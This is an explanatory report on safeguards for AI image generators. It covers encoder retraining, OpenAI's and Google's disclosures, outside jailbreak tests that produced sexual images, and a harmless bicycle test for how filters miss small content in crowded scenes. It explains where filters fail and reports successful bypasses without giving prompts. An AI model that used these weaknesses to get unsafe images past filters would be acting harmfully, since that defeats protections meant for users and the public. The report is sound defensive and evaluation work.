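The 2022 filter removed about two-thirds of the sexual pictures and few of the violent ones, as its concept list would suggest. Cleaner training data reduced sexual pictures less than the filter did and did not reduce hateful ones. SafePatch did best in all four columns, but its lead is smaller than Meng and colleagues imply. They put the competing methods at around 20 percent, although SAFEGEN reached 11 percent and another method 12. On a separate set of explicit prompts, SAFEGEN removed 98.6 percent of the nudity and SafePatch 94.4 percent.

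Meng and colleagues used one of the classifiers, NudeNet, both to screen SafePatch's training pictures and to evaluate its results. Any kind of nudity that NudeNet misses could therefore enter the training data and later be counted as safe in the results. A person also reviewed the training pictures, which makes this less likely. Still, a safeguard and its test can have correlated errors, just as two filters can.

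Meng and colleagues report that harmless pictures kept their quality and still matched their captions. One of their measures was the CLIP similarity between picture and caption. CLIP responds mostly to prominent objects, so the similarity score could easily stay about the same even if SafePatch had removed a small harmless one.

Each safeguard was tested alone. If the errors of SafePatch and the 2022 filter were independent, using both would cut the share of sexual pictures from 23 percent to about 1.7 percent. OpenAI's thinking mode is a reason to expect a worse result, since the pictures that SafePatch fails to correct may also be hard for the filter to catch.

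### Changing the encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to convert prompts into embeddings. A developer can retrain that encoder to place the embedding of an unsafe request near that of a safe one, so that the generator produces a safe image. With Safe-CLIP, an early method, the encoder lost about 22 percent of its accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures without labelled examples.

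Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, traced part of this loss to the way Safe-CLIP chose its safe targets. It gave each unsafe caption one fixed partner, sometimes a poor match, and pushed the embedding away from other captions that would have suited it better. A caption about a gun on a table next to a child, for instance, had a partner about a cake and fruit. SafeR-CLIP chooses the safe caption closest in meaning, so it needs to change the encoder less. For an unsafe picture with embedding v, training minimises

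log(1 + exp(cos(v, unsafe caption) − cos(v, safe caption)))

This falls as the image moves from the unsafe caption towards the safe one. Yousaf and colleagues report up to 8 percent better accuracy than earlier methods, with comparable safety. Much of the 22 percent loss probably remains.

This kind of retraining would weaken an output filter that used the same encoder. Stable Diffusion's filter recognises a forbidden picture when its embedding is close to that of a forbidden phrase, and the formula above trains the encoder to move the two apart. Pictures of bicycles would score lower, so more of them would pass. The charity should therefore use the retrained encoder in its generator and keep the ordinary one in its filter. Rando and colleagues had suggested the opposite retraining for the filter, to make unsafe content count for more.

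Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, found another source of damage in the training data. Researchers can't ethically collect real unsafe pictures on a large scale, so they have a language model rewrite harmless captions around a harmful concept and then generate pictures from them. Safe-CLIP treated every resulting caption and picture as unsafe, while Poppi and colleagues labelled captions and pictures separately.

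| Caption | Picture | Share of generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

In 47.7 percent of pairs, the old method would have taught the encoder to treat something harmless as unsafe. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. ShieldCLIP changes the encoder's response only to the unsafe part of a pair. Poppi and colleagues report that it led to fewer harmful outputs than earlier retrained encoders in two versions of Stable Diffusion and in LLaVA, while remaining useful for ordinary content.

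A service needs an output filter even if its prompt filter is excellent. In the same results, about one in seven of the unsafe pictures came from a safe caption, so a perfect prompt filter would have let them through. It would also have blocked the 30.5 percent of requests in which an unsafe caption produced a harmless picture. These captions came from a model told to write something harmful, so the shares would be different for ordinary requests.

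A retrained encoder helps only generators that use the same encoder. ShieldCLIP's training covers 28 categories of harm, so protection outside them is uncertain. Padding an unsafe prompt might also make the encoder less effective at redirecting it, just as padding weakens a prompt filter that relies on one embedding.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI describes safeguards at nearly every stage of ChatGPT Images 2.5. It uses classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data. Before generation, a language model checks each request against policy, and a reasoning model checks the text and images that go into the generator, including whether the combination would produce a malicious edit. The same reasoning model then checks the finished image.

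The system card reports what happened when OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for the version called Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
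| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The generator itself produced acceptable images for most hateful and violent requests. Protection against sexual images depended almost entirely on blocking, so a weakness shared by the filters would matter most for sexual content.

Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 1.64 percent of the same prompts, but none of the differences in this outcome were statistically significant. The counts are small, and the percentages for sexual content are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0. The card for Images 2.0, the older model, reported a failure rate of 0.87 percent, about half as high, so either the test or the system must have changed, and rates from different cards aren't comparable.

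At OpenAI's volume, even a low failure rate can mean many failures. If one image in 10,000 came from a request as adversarial as the test prompts, a failure rate of 1.09 percent would mean users saw about 4,400 unsafe images each week.

Neither card gives a false-positive rate, although OpenAI published one for its image generator in 2025. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of an improvement came from more accurate filtering and how much from blocking more content overall. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later card for Images 2.6 and one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

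Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists filtered training data, several kinds of safety training and filters in the finished product. It also mentions safety tests by specialist teams and by evaluators outside the development team. The card gives scores with margins of error on nine measures of image quality and editing, but no error rate for any safeguard. A business could use this documentation to compare the two companies' models on image quality, but not on their filters.

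### Outside tests and suspended accounts

In June 2026, the BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images, and OpenAI added safeguards in response, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In October, news outlets covered *RISE* (2026), in which the company White Circle got recent OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Google had detailed its response.

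These results concern whole systems, so they aren't evidence about dilution in particular. They also don't contradict OpenAI's figure of about 1 percent, because that figure applies to a fixed set of prompts, as the card acknowledges, whereas an outside tester can keep changing the approach until something works and then reuse it. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reports that newer models were said to be more vulnerable in the October test, while OpenAI's fixed test found no significant change in how often its newer models showed unsafe images.

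Different companies' safeguards can also fail against the same attack. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the technique Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot.

Suspending accounts limits how many times a person can try to get past the filters. If each attempt has an independent 4 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the service suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, that chance falls to 34 percent.

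If the false-positive rate is 1 percent, an honest user who makes 1,000 requests will have about ten blocked. Before suspending an account, the operator therefore needs to consider what proportion of its requests the filters block, and to have a person review doubtful cases. For biological misuse, OpenAI's system cards describe a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. Suspension does little against a prompt that someone else has already perfected, because the prompt may work on the first attempt.

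### A dilution test with harmless pictures

A defender can measure dilution without producing forbidden images. They can use one harmless concept throughout, vary its size and the amount of other content separately, and count how often the filter misses the concept at a fixed false-positive rate.

The charity already has a bicycle filter. Other operators would first need to make their filter detect bicycles. In a filter like Stable Diffusion's, they can add "bicycle" to the concept list. For a vision-language model, they need to write a rule against bicycles. If the filter is a trained classifier, they need to retrain it on bicycle pictures, ideally using as many as the original training set had of forbidden images.

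The tester then makes scenes in 3D software or by pasting images together, so that the same bicycle can appear at several sizes, against a blank background and among increasing numbers of other objects. Its position should vary in the same way at every size. Each scene also needs a copy without the bicycle. These copies are the harmless pictures, and the tester sets one threshold for the whole test so that the filter blocks 1 percent of them. Estimating such a low rate takes many pictures. Even with 3,000 copies and 30 false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

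The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Bicycle's share of the frame | Missed on a blank background | Missed with 5 other objects | Missed with 20 other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 31% |
| 2% | 48% | 66% | 83% |

Each column shows how the miss rate changes with size, and each row shows how it changes with other content. When a bicycle fills 10 percent of the frame, this filter misses 6 percent of the pictures because of size and other ordinary errors, and dilution raises that to 31 percent. Each figure is based on 300 pictures, so a miss rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

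The tester should also report the false-positive rate separately for each number of objects in the image, because a filter that checks regions may block few empty scenes and many crowded ones. An overall rate of 1 percent would hide this difference.

McNemar's test compares two filters on the same pictures by counting the cases where only one of them is right, since the other cases don't show which filter is better. OpenAI used this test to compare its models. For example, one filter might be right on 28 of the 40 bicycle pictures on which the two disagree. If the filters were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

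Pasted scenes give good control but don't look like what a generator draws. A second round should therefore use the service's own generator, with short and long requests for a bicycle. People should check which pictures contain one, because *RISE* describes automatic judging of images as noisy, and an automatic judge might miss the same small bicycles as the filter. The tester can also use this round to measure the layers together, by recording each layer's verdict on every request, even after another layer has blocked it. If the share of bicycles that both layers miss rises faster with longer prompts than it would if they failed independently, dilution is making them fail together.

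A good result for bicycles doesn't guarantee a good result for nudity or violence, because the encoder may have learned some of these concepts better than others. The test is more reliable for comparing two designs, or the same filter before and after a repair. An operator who has found a weakness this way can check it on a small, access-controlled set of real forbidden images.

### Reporting failures

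Outsiders will find failures that a company's own tests miss, and the company needs a way to receive their reports. Mindgard says it told OpenAI about the ChatGPT problem in May 2026 and got only an automated reply. The researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Reports should go to someone who can reproduce the failure and tell whoever reported it when to expect a fix.

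Blocking a reported prompt may not repair the weakness behind it. Capital FM also describes an earlier flaw involving fake nude pictures of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but Mindgard said another approach still worked. Before closing a report, a company should test variations that its engineers didn't use in the repair and invite whoever found the flaw to try again.

Public records can warn other operators. OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a short AI-written summary that names the generators involved (DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion), the kind of harm and the university whose researchers found the problem. This is enough to alert an operator but not to show whether a particular filter has the same weakness. A more technical record could show this without including a working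 prompt, as in this invented entry for the charity's filter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Bicycle output filter, version 3 |
| Failure | Misses small bicycles in crowded scenes |
| Measurement | 31% missed when the bicycle fills 10% of the frame among 20 other objects, at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Also affected | Any app using the same encoder, concept list and thresholds |
| Status | Region check in testing; no repair released |
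| Interim advice | Send crowded scenes to a slower filter |

The "also affected" field matters most for open filters, because their developers may not know who uses them. Someone who installed Stable Diffusion's filter in an app in 2022 would have learned of the filter's weaknesses only by coming across the paper by Rando and colleagues.
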